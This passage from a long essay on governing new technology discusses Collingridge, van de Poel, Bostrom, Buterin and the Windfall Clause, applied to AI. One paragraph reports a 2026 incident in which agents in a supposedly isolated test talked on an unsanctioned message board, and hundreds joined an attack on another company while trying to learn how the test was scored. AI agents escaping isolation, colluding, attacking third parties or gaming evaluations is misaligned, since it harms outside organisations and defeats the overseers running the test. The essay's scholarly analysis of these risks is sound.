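A simple formula, which is not Collingridge's own, shows how these criteria fit together. Suppose a mistaken decision does *h* units of harm a month, people take *d* months to discover the mistake and *r* months to remedy it, and the remedy costs *c*. The total loss is *h*(*d* + *r*) + *c*. Forecasters try to estimate *h*, which people know least about when a technology is new. The other quantities depend more on design and organisation, so planners can often estimate them early. They may know that a power station would take ten years to replace without knowing what will go wrong with it. If two options could do the same harm a month, the one with the shorter delays and the cheaper remedy is better, however large *h* turns out to be. But if one remedy is quick and expensive and the other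 is slow and cheap, the choice depends on *h*.

Technology that is easy to correct can also be more expensive. Many small power stations are easier to replace than one large one, but their electricity may cost more. Collingridge accepted this trade-off because the savings from a large system are worth little if it turns out to be a mistake.

Collingridge distinguished correcting particular errors in a technology from controlling its overall direction. For example, a bank can fix a fault in its app within an hour, but a country that has closed most of its bank branches because of such apps would need years to bring back counter service, even if every app worked perfectly.

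### How technologies become hard to change

Collingridge used the word "entrenchment" for the way a technology becomes hard to change. The most familiar cause is that other technologies come to depend on it. After oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, carmakers designed engines that needed the new fuel, and refineries invested in producing it. Removing the lead later meant changing the engines and refineries too. Expert opinion can become entrenched in the same way. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on exposure to lead, and his findings led to a mistaken safety threshold. Collingridge thought such dogmatism thrives when large organisations commission the experts and nobody independent examines their work.

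Large scale and long lead times, the delays between a decision and its first results, also make mistakes harder to correct. Collingridge studied both in tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A large plant with specialised infrastructure may produce things cheaply once it is running. But if it takes ten years to build, its planners learn little from operating it until they have spent the money, and by then they may have ordered several more. If they built twenty small plants one after another, they could learn from the first before paying for the last.

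Competition can narrow people's choices even while it speeds up innovation. Once rival companies or countries envision the same future, they compete to reach it first and stop exploring alternatives. This describes frontier AI developers fairly well, since they have mostly competed to train larger and more general models.

Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Officials build extra power stations in case demand grows, the new supply encourages people to use more electricity, and the increased demand then seems to prove the officials right. AI data centres could have the same effect if spare capacity encourages uses that nobody would otherwise have wanted.

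### Objections to Collingridge

Most of the causes of entrenchment that Collingridge identified are social, so some critics' charge that he treated technology as separate from society seems unfair. He made much the same reply in 1985. Genus and Stirling find other weaknesses more serious. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in criticising it, but he never explained how to identify them or how to give them influence over much more powerful organisations. He also thought that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps, but in an emergency such as climate change, small steps may come too late. Genus and Stirling answer that many small changes can add up to a transformation, but they admit that the tension remains.

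Decision-makers can sometimes act urgently and still prefer decisions they can correct later. A government in a hurry to cut emissions, for example, can favour solar panels, which it can install in batches, over a plant that takes fifteen years to build. The preference stops being useful only when every fast option is also permanent.

Genus and Stirling defend Collingridge mainly for what he contributes to accountability. It would be unfair to blame an official in 2030 for effects that nobody could have foreseen in 2020, but citizens could have asked in 2020 whether the decision was open to criticism, included the people it affected and could be reversed. Genus and Stirling would judge technologies by these qualities, which people can assess when the decision is made, and they call democracy itself the most responsible way to govern innovation. But the qualities can conflict. Collingridge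 wrote in 1992 that learning by trial and error requires interest groups that share power, each with a veto. Those vetoes would prevent some mistakes but also let any group that profited from a mistake block its correction.

### Responsible innovation and the SPICE project

Research funders took up some of these ideas under the name of responsible innovation. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, gave it four dimensions:

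- Anticipation means exploring what might happen, including unlikely effects, without claiming to predict.
- Reflexivity means that researchers and their institutions examine their own purposes and assumptions.
- Inclusion means listening to the public and to others outside the usual circle of experts.
- Responsiveness means being able to change direction as a result.

Of these dimensions, responsiveness is the closest to correctability. The others achieve little without it, because an organisation can consult everyone and then carry on as before.

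The framework grew partly out of a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its researchers were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They planned to test a delivery system by pumping water through a hose attached to a balloon one kilometre above an airfield. The water could not have affected the climate, but the test would have been a visible step towards a technology that could. The research councils that funded the project therefore set up a stage gate, a point at which work must stop until reviewers have approved the next step. Macnaghten chaired the panel of reviewers, which had five criteria:

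1. The team had identified the risks, and could manage them and show that they were acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had plans to explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. It had described the possible applications and impacts, and had arranged to keep them under review.
5. It had ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

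In June 2011 the panel decided that the team had met the first two criteria but had more to do on the others. The councils postponed the test, and campaign groups called for its cancellation. In May 2012 the researchers abandoned the test but continued their laboratory and computer work. They cited the lack of international rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project as reasons for abandoning the test.

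An ordinary safety review would probably have let the test go ahead, so at the gate the panel considered questions that such reviews leave out. But the panel only asked for more work, and the researchers themselves called off the test. The councils could insist on a gate because they controlled the funding. A company that pays for its own research has no such funder to satisfy, and its investors may reward it for going faster.

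### Foresight methods applied to AI

In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) applied the framework to AI. He judged the field weak on all four dimensions and tried three methods to improve its anticipation and reflexivity.

The first was to question experts systematically. In February 2017 Brundage and colleagues held a workshop on malicious uses of AI, which led to a widely read report a year later. The experts foresaw fake media in general and the dangers of AI-written text, but they did not consider "revenge porn" made by putting someone's face into a pornographic video, which appeared soon afterwards. The warning about text became relevant in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and initially released only part of it, partly because people might use it for disinformation. Brundage had joined OpenAI by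 then and helped write the announcement.

The second method was scenario planning, in which participants work through several different futures. Nine AI experts answered surveys at a workshop in June 2017. All of them thought that AI research was mostly or completely open at the time, but they disagreed about how open it should be in future. Three wanted it mostly or completely open, two preferred an even mixture and four wanted it mostly closed. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the answers suggest that better information would not settle the dispute over openness, because the experts already agreed about how open research was.

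Formal modelling gave mixed results. Brundage and a colleague tried to simulate what happens when AI developers share their research, and soon found that nobody had worked out the basic rules for how sharing changes capability. If a developer with a capability of 10 shares everything with one that has 20, and vice versa, both might end up with 20, the leader's level, or with 30, if their knowledge adds up. If each absorbs only part of what the other knows, the result would be different again. The simulation often produced implausible leaps in capability, and Brundage never completed it.

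Brundage had more success with game theory. Many people describe competition in AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cutting corners on safety whatever the other does. Brundage suggested that it might instead be a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer to share the stag, so each will cooperate if confident that the other will. Rivals in a stag hunt therefore mainly need assurance about each other's intentions, while in a prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to change the rewards. Brundage did not establish which game describes AI better, and the answer depends partly on what the rivals believe.

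These methods were useful for exposing assumptions and disagreements that people had not noticed. Their record supports Collingridge's low expectations of forecasting, because a group of specialists in AI misuse missed one of the first widespread abuses of AI.

### New technology as a social experiment

If foresight always misses something, introducing a new technology amounts to an experiment on society. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have little experience of operating it. Google's camera-equipped glasses were experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be only partly experimental. Engineers have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, but they have hardly begun to gain experience of storing nuclear waste, which can remain dangerous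 for 10,000 years.

Such experiments take place whether or not anyone calls them experiments. Van de Poel wants people to conduct them deliberately, and he looked to medicine for standards. He reviewed three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American regulations known as the Common Rule. Nearly every obligation in them matched one of four principles of bioethics. He then adapted the obligations into sixteen conditions for technology.

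Non-maleficence, the duty not to do harm, supports the first seven:

1. There is no other reasonable way left to learn about the risks and benefits.
2. Someone monitors the data and the risks, with respect for privacy.
3. Those in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment.
4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable.
5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.
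6. They keep the arrangements flexible and avoid locking society into the technology.
7. They do not undermine resilience, the ability to cope with surprises.

Beneficence, the duty to do good, supports two:

8. It is reasonable to expect some benefit to society.
9. It is clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment, from setting it up to stopping it.

Respect for autonomy supports four:

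10. The people affected know about the experiment.
11. Democratically legitimate bodies have approved it.
12. The people affected can influence how others set it up, run it and end it.
13. They can withdraw from it.

Justice supports the last three:

14. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or gain particular benefits from it.
15. The hazards and benefits fall fairly on different groups.
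16. Any harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, the victims receive compensation.

Condition 8 is weaker than its medical equivalent, which requires the benefits to outweigh the risks. Van de Poel dropped that comparison because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to make it. He describes the conditions as a framework for argument and allows stronger moral reasons to override any of them. This makes the framework flexible but easy to abuse. A developer that launched a powerful chatbot worldwide in one day would fail condition 5 and probably condition 11, but it could still cite conditions 8 and 10 and argue that the expected benefits justified failing the others.

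### Can a society give informed consent?

Doctors normally need informed consent from each person they experiment on. In 1983 Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same standard for engineering. But a whole society cannot consent the way a patient can, so one might conclude that nobody may experiment on it.

Van de Poel accepts the first point, because a developer cannot find everyone whom a new technology might affect. Even if it could, requiring consent from all of them would let any one person veto something of great benefit to everyone else. Refusing a drug usually affects only the patient who refuses it, whereas a nuclear accident affects a whole region. Nor can anyone give the subjects enough information, because some of the information about an experimental technology does not exist yet. But van de Poel rejects the conclusion, because consent matters as a way of respecting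 autonomy, and conditions 10 to 13 offer other ways of doing that. Conditions 14 to 16 protect minorities from a majority that would approve an experiment that would harm them.

This reply works well for a local trial, such as driverless buses in a town whose council has voted for them. It is less convincing for general-purpose AI. People who refuse to use a chatbot still cannot withdraw from a job market in which most employers use one, and a parliament's approval does not cover people in other countries. If people can neither refuse an experiment nor leave it, those who run it have a stronger duty to keep it small, reversible and easy to stop. Correctability can then partly replace the kind of consent used in medicine, but only if the people affected have some say in when the experiment ends.

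The law often requires much less than this of companies. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, points out that scientists need approval from an ethics board before they interview people for a study. A company can usually test different versions of its service on millions of unsuspecting users without such approval. Mollen finds no moral difference that justifies this gap. It also allows a university team to avoid review by leaving the sensitive part of a joint project to a corporate partner. Mollen wants similar standards for both, but unless these were applied proportionately, a committee would have to review even a change in the colour of a button.

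### Procedures for AI in education

Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, propose one way of keeping reviews in proportion. They turn van de Poel's sixteen conditions into four procedures for researchers and ethics committees:

- Researchers test a tool gradually, first by consulting the people it may affect, then with small controlled prototypes and finally with field experiments.
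- They give users a way to report problems, and look for side effects such as dependence on the tool.
- They register in advance why they expect the tool to work, and design a test that could prove them wrong.
- They submit the experiment to democratic oversight, which may mean that an ethics committee refers a riskier one to a public committee.

The review becomes stricter the more the tool does by itself, which is rated on a scale of six levels. At level 2 the software offers information and the teacher stays in full control, while at level 6 the software controls everything. Dekker and colleagues recommend gradual testing at the lower levels and would require it from level 4, where teachers begin to hand over oversight some of the time. From that level, researchers would also have to ask users about problems rather than wait for reports.

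The scale is practical, but it measures only one source of risk. A fully automated game in a single classroom could do less damage than a writing assistant that leaves the teacher in charge but weakens the skills of millions of pupils. Ethics committees also have no power over a company that sells directly to schools. Dekker and colleagues recognise that the procedures need outside support and suggest that funders, journals and policymakers make them a condition of funding or publication.

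### From designed-in values to meta-values

Another response to uncertain effects is to build good values into a technology from the start. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed this approach, called value-sensitive design, starting in the 1990s. Designers find out whom a system will affect and what those people care about, and turn these values into technical requirements. To protect privacy, for example, they might design a phone to process voice commands on the device without sending the recordings to a server.

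Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that AI needs such design but that it is not enough. He distinguishes three causes of unintended effects:

- a lack of due care, when designers could have foreseen an effect but did not
- ignorance, when they could not reasonably have known about it
- indeterminacy, when the effect depends on events or choices that are still to come

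Value-sensitive design mainly makes designers more careful. Ignorance and indeterminacy remain, and they are greater for AI than for most machines because AI systems can act by themselves, respond to their surroundings and adapt. A system may even lose the values its designers gave it.

Researchers in machine ethics have proposed giving AI its own moral reasoning so that it keeps its development within bounds. Van de Poel objects that people do not understand human morality well enough to reproduce it, and that more complex control systems tend to create more surprises. He would keep changes in AI systems under meaningful human control through what he calls meta-values, which limit how a system may evolve, whatever its purpose. His candidates include reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. For example, a system could store earlier versions of itself so that people could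 restore one, and records of its changes would help them find out what had gone wrong. He leaves out fairness and harmlessness because their meaning depends more on context and is more likely to change.

Restoring an earlier version corrects the system but, as van de Poel acknowledges, does not undo what it has already done, so reversibility has limits. Even so, the idea has gained official attention, and in 2026 advisers to the European Union issued a statement about AI deployments that are hard to reverse. Van de Poel also wants designers to build in the meta-values so firmly that no later adaptation can remove them, but any mistake they make in doing this could be just as hard to remove. It would be safer to prevent the system from changing these constraints while leaving authorised people able to do so.

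In the same paper, van de Poel wrote that the worry about AI surpassing people and taking over was not very realistic, at least for the foreseeable future. He saw more reason to worry about AI that was not intelligent enough for its tasks. That reasoning has dated quickly. The independent evaluator METR investigated a July 2026 incident and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents in an OpenAI test had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. This was far from a takeover, and the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

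In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR gave its best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low that July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This still supports the view that a takeover was not imminent, but the support depends on a limit that developers are working to remove. Meta-values were meant for systems that merely drift from their purpose, but they would have to remain effective against systems that actively work around restrictions.

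### Publishing a model's weights or staging access to it

The choice between publishing a model's weights and offering the model through an online interface is a good test of these ideas. With staged access, the developer keeps the weights and admits a few testers first, then more users as it learns more about the model. The table applies criteria from Collingridge and van de Poel to a new model whose potential for misuse is unknown.

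| Criterion | Publishing the weights | Staged access through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Anyone can study the model, but nobody can monitor all its uses | The developer can monitor use, but outsiders see only what it allows |
| Correcting errors | Each holder decides whether to install a correction | The developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone |
| Control cost | High if others must build defences against misuse | Low at first, but higher as customers come to depend on the model |
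| Scaling up | Everyone gains access at once | The developer can pause between stages |
| Keeping options open | The developer cannot return to restricted access | The developer can still publish later |
| Avoiding dependence | Users can keep and adapt their own copies | Users depend on one company |

Staged access does better than publication on correction, scaling up and keeping options open, but worse on dependence. Publication also resembles the many small units that Collingridge preferred to a few large ones. Neither is clearly better for finding errors, because publication brings in more researchers, but under staged access the developer is better placed to notice a group of users planning fraud.

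Whether publishing a model's weights reduces the total loss from a flaw depends on who wants the flaw corrected. Suppose that a flaw does 10 units of harm a month. With staged access, the developer takes four months to find it and one to repair it, at a cost of 5. By the earlier formula, the loss is 10 × (4 + 1) + 5, or 55. If the weights are public, outsiders find the flaw in one month. If it is an ordinary defect, such as bad arithmetic, users install the correction within another month, again at a cost of 5. The loss is then only 25, so publication is better. But if the flaw helps criminals break into computers, they will keep the uncorrected model. Suppose that defenders need 24 months and 50 units to protect themselves. The loss is then 10 × (1 + 24) + 50, or 300. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difference between the cases, since publication speeds up the correction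 of flaws that users dislike but prevents the correction of those that some users want to exploit.

Developers can also combine the two options. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, publishing the weights of a small version in February and those of the full model in November. Each step was irreversible, but the delay gave OpenAI and its partners time to study the risks before the next one. They found that the model's writing could deceive people and that software would struggle to detect it reliably. OpenAI still published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

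Van de Poel's conditions cover matters that the arithmetic leaves out. A developer that provides access through an interface can stop the experiment, but condition 3 also requires it to be willing to stop, which becomes less likely once millions of customers depend on the model. Neither option involves democratic approval unless a public body takes part. The case for staged access weakens if a rival has already published an equally capable model, because withholding another one then prevents little misuse. For a model much more capable than those already public, starting with staged access is the easier choice to correct, provided independent researchers can examine the model closely enough to find what the developer has missed.

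## Principles proposed for superintelligence, from 2002

Staged release, like most of Collingridge's advice, assumes that people will survive their mistakes and learn from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that this holds for every technology. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) discussed dangers that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He called trial and error futile against these existential risks because humanity might not recover from the first error. One such risk was superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual field.

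Bostrom also rejected maximin. People cannot reduce the chance of extinction to zero, so every option has the same worst outcome, and under maximin they should choose whichever is most enjoyable in the meantime. He instead proposed "maxipok", the rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Maxipok avoids maximin's absurd result, but it requires the kind of probabilities that Gardiner later tried to avoid using.

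### Differential technological development

Bostrom thought that bans could not remove these dangers. Someone will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent states and hardly any ban prevents every violation. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a little smuggling does little harm. But if someone could build microscopic machines that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere, a single violation might be fatal.

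He argued that people can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed differential technological development, or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. In biology, for example, governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. A determinist can accept this principle, because even if Barnett and colleagues are right that societies eventually build whatever gives a large advantage, the order could still determine whether they survive.

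In 2002 Bostrom used the order of arrival to argue that superintelligence should come early. His comparison was with advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom. A superintelligence could help people to develop defences against dangerous nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Let *s* be the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence, *n* the chance of one from nanotechnology without a superintelligence's help, and *m* the smaller chance with that help. The chances of surviving both are:

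- (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*) if nanotechnology comes first
- (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) if superintelligence comes first

Because *m* is smaller than *n*, it's better for superintelligence to come first, however large *s* is, as long as *s* is the same in either order. If *s* is 20%, *n* is 10% and *m* is 1%, for example, the chance of survival is 72% with nanotechnology first and about 79% with superintelligence first. But Bostrom wrote that, although people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, those who face them later may be better prepared. If an early arrival raised *s* from 20% to 30%, the chance of survival with superintelligence first would fall to about 69%, and it would be better for nanotechnology to come first. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave much more attention to this preparation, especially to working out how to control a superintelligence before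 anyone builds one.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon broadened the principle to "differential intellectual progress", in which society's wisdom and understanding of risks advance faster than its technological power. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford also broadened it in 2022, presenting differential technology development as a principle of responsible innovation. They distinguished several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the dangerous technology safer, limit the damage, or provide the same benefits with less danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

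### Buterin's d/acc

The version that reached the largest audience came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded partly to "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He credited the core idea to the earlier literature on differential technology development.

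Buterin also argued that free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland, for example, could leave much of its power to its cantons partly because its mountains deterred invaders. Technology can give similar protection elsewhere. If buildings have good air filters and laboratories can produce vaccines within weeks, governments have less reason to impose lockdowns during a pandemic. If computers are secure, the police have less reason to violate people's privacy to catch hackers.

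In 2002, Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies most worth promoting because it would make regulations easier to enforce. Buterin departed from this view, objecting to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and rely on its good intentions. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he argued that central authorities are often the source of the danger, citing the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

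Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism came from people who expected superintelligence within about six years. If they were right, there would be no time to build all these defences, so people would also need to slow dangerous work. His first proposal was legal liability, mainly for users of AI, but also for developers, companies that offer AI as a service, and perhaps the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. Liability would give those owners a reason to secure their systems beforehand.

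If liability proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause", meaning the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. In one design, industrial AI chips would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would cover all such chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one company over another. But any one of them could stop nearly all industrial AI by refusing to sign, and that much central power is in tension with a philosophy of decentralisation.

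### Sorting protective research from dangerous research

Every version of the principle requires people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, preferably before they exist. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay about Bostrom's later work, accepts that discovering technologies in some orders is more dangerous than in others, but it assumes that nobody knows how risky a technology is before someone invents it. If that is right, differential development has a sensible goal but offers no guidance on how to reach it. Collingridge's problem of ignorance therefore also applies to choosing which research to pursue.

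In 2002, for example, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", while many who now invoke his principle want to slow it down. Research done for safety can also have other effects. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions. The method later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people, which intensified the competition to build more powerful ones.

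Buterin admits that any classification will be imperfect. Nuclear weapons favour attackers, for example, while he thinks nuclear power favours neither side. He replies that people still find the concept of freedom useful even though they disagree about what counts as freedom. This is a fair answer if most cases are clear, and finished products are easier to classify than basic research. An air filter is of little use to an attacker, but knowledge of how a virus spreads could help someone design either a vaccine or a weapon. The principle is therefore a better guide to which products governments should subsidise than to which scientific questions they should leave alone. Funders can also limit the consequences of misjudgements with stage gates like the one in the SPICE project.

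### The common good principle and Asilomar

Even a superintelligence that arrived in the right order could serve only its owners. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore proposed the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought companies could accept it early at almost no cost, for instance by promising to distribute any profit above a trillion dollars a year to everyone in the world. Few shareholders would expect to lose anything, because no company had ever earned nearly that much.

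A slightly reworded version became the last of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, held in California in January 2017. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants supported it. Four of the principles bear most directly on advanced AI:

- **Race avoidance:** teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards.
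- **Capability caution:** because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- **Recursive self-improvement:** AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number must be under strict safety and control measures.
- **Common good:** superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity, not one state or organisation.

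Thousands of people signed, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. The high threshold for agreement explains why support was so broad and why the text is vague. It does not specify the "strict" measures or who would impose them. Musk and Sutskever have since founded further AI companies, xAI in 2023 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. This doesn't breach the principle of race avoidance, since rivals can still cooperate on safety standards. But the principle can do little to slow a race because it allows any number of competitors to enter.

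### The vector field approach

"Widely shared ethical ideals" leaves open what to do when people's ideals differ. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) tried to find advice that people with different ideals could all accept. They wrote the first version in 2016, when all three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They assumed, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence might arrive this century and rapidly transform the economy.

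Their method starts from the weight, *X*, that someone gives today to a goal such as economic equality. The function *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) then gives the weight that the same person should attach to the goal in the special circumstances, *Y*, that superintelligence would bring. This avoids asking how important the goal really is.

In the simplest case, the function adds a fixed amount. On a scale from 0 to 10, a socialist might give equality a weight of 7 and a libertarian might give it 1. If the circumstances justify adding 2, the socialist should move to 9 and the libertarian to 3. They still disagree about how important equality is, but they agree on the direction of change. The term "vector field" comes from mathematics, where it means an assignment of an arrow to each point in a space. Here the points are moral and political positions, and the arrows show which way each should move. The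 function can also change what a goal means, because some kinds of inequality might stop mattering while others become more important.

The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if every ideology required a different response, the function would be no more than a "lookup table". They also exclude advice that defeats itself when everyone follows it. For example, new circumstances might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want a general policy of more attacks.

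They found twelve desiderata, or desirable qualities, and arranged them in four groups.

| Group | Expected circumstance | What deserves more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous technical opportunities | Expeditious progress |
| | Danger from the AI itself | AI safety |
| | Possible catastrophic failures of coordination | Conditional stabilization |
| | Fast and disruptive change | Non-turbulence |
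| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk | Universal benefit |
| | Vast new wealth | Epsilon-magnanimity |
| | Large shifts in wealth and power | Continuity |
| Population | Digital minds that people could mistreat | Mind crime prevention |
| | Digital minds that can multiply quickly | Population policy |
| Process | Unfamiliar and technical decisions | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding |
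| | Very fast events | Speed and decisiveness |
| | Established norms that may stop working | Adaptability |

The efficiency group concerns the total benefit available. Speed matters partly because a superintelligence might discover how to stop ageing, so people alive now could gain or lose centuries of life depending on when it arrives. But safety may require delay, and the method does not determine how to balance speed against safety.

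The allocation group concerns who gets the benefits. Machines that replace workers would shift income from wage earners to the owners of capital, who are fewer and richer, and automated security forces could let a regime survive without wide support. Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people would want insurance against such shifts, because nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Most people would also prefer guaranteed control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, which is a reason to distribute power widely.

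The desiderata on population are the least familiar. Bostrom and colleagues use "mind crime" for computation that is wrong in itself, such as running a sentient program that suffers. Such suffering would be easy to overlook because the program may be unable to show it. Digital minds could also overwhelm a democracy. If each had one vote, a wealthy candidate could pay for a million copies of a loyal supporter. Society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit how many new persons are created, or let wealthy people buy elections. One remedy would be to make voters share their vote with any copies they create, so that copying brings no extra influence.

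The best example in the process group is the "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. Consent normally makes a deal acceptable, but consent obtained this way would mean little. The law might then treat an agreement as valid only if the person had a capable AI adviser. In the same group, Bostrom and colleagues call for rapid decisions and even rapid constitutional change, but add that it would work as well to slow AI down so that ordinary politics can keep up.

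### Compensation for risk

The case for universal benefit relies less on speculation about future societies. Bostrom and colleagues ask readers to imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone alive to some risk of death.
2. The girl bears her share of that risk, although she takes no part in the project and has not agreed to it.
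3. Fairness requires that people who bear a project's risks receive a commensurate share of its benefits if it succeeds.
4. Therefore she ought to receive a share.

Courts usually award compensation after the harm has happened. If superintelligence killed everyone, no compensation could be paid afterwards, so any compensation must be for the exposure to risk itself. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the "probabilistic harm" that others' activities impose on them, especially when full compensation after the event is impossible or unlikely. They caution that if innovators had to pay for the risks they spread but received no credit for the benefits, they might abandon projects that would have done more good than harm.

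In an example with invented figures, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 and compensation for a death is $1 million, each person should receive $1,000. For 7.6 billion people, the total is $7.6 trillion, or about 9% of world output in 2017. If the risk is 1 in 10, the total is more than nine times world output, and a developer could pay it only from the wealth that a successful superintelligence would create.

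The promised compensation therefore depends on success. If the girl died of an ordinary illness before the wealth arrived, she would receive nothing for the risk she had borne. The principle also gives people exposed to a risk a claim to payment without settling whether anyone may expose them to it. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street does not gain the right to do so by leaving money for the people the bullet might have hit.

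### Sharing a much larger economy

If superintelligence succeeded, it could make generosity very cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the economy would have to be for 5% of world output to give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year:

- 7.6 billion people × $40,000 = $304 trillion a year
- $304 trillion ÷ 0.05 = about $6 quadrillion of world output

World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to be about 75 times as large by the first measure and nearly 50 times as large by the second. Five percent of the $81 trillion would have given each person only about $530.

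Growth by a factor of 50 to 75 takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about 210 years. But the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the economy might double every year or even every month once human-level machine intelligence arrives, which would shorten the wait to six years or six months. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the growth rate. This calculation covers only the cash income, although Bostrom and colleagues imagine the same 5% also paying for advanced health care and other services.

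They draw a more general lesson, which they call epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Whether people give 1% or 10% matters greatly in a poor world, but in an extremely rich one even 0.1% might give everyone a good life, so the most important thing is that they give something. The same reasoning applies to any cause, such as the welfare of farm animals, that many people support a little and hardly anyone opposes except because of its cost. This makes generosity easier to agree on but doesn't limit power, since a ruler who owned 99.9% of the world could give away the rest and still decide everything else.

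### The Windfall Clause

A promise to share wealth is worth little if a company can break it once it becomes rich. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, including Dafoe and Flynn, developed Bostrom's suggestion into the Windfall Clause, a contract that commits an AI company in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. They measured such profits as a share of world output, so that only a company that had transformed the economy would have to pay much.

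Suppose a company promises 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any profit above that. At 2017 output, the thresholds would be $81 billion and $810 billion. A company with profits of $50 billion would owe nothing. One with profits of $1.62 trillion would owe about $169 billion, with $7 billion from the lower band and $162 billion from the upper one.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors could lawfully sign such a contract because it might benefit the company, for instance by winning public goodwill and making hostile regulation less likely. Unlike the common good principle, the clause has definite answers to all five questions for a commitment. It binds a named company, published profits trigger it, the contract fixes the payment, accountants can check compliance, and a beneficiary can sue to enforce it.

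The contract would be hardest to enforce when it mattered most, because a company with profits on that scale might be more powerful than the courts. The company could also avoid payment by reinvesting its earnings or moving them to a subsidiary, unless the contract anticipated this. And because payment depends on profit, while the girl's claim is based on risk, a company that endangered everyone but earned only $50 billion would owe her nothing.

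In the five years after the proposal appeared, no frontier developer publicly signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI had adopted a related idea in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and reserved any excess for its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025. A non-profit called the Windfall Trust is working on how to hold and distribute such money. That work would also be useful if a government taxed the profits instead, which would not require the companies' agreement.

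### Is conditional stabilization neutral?

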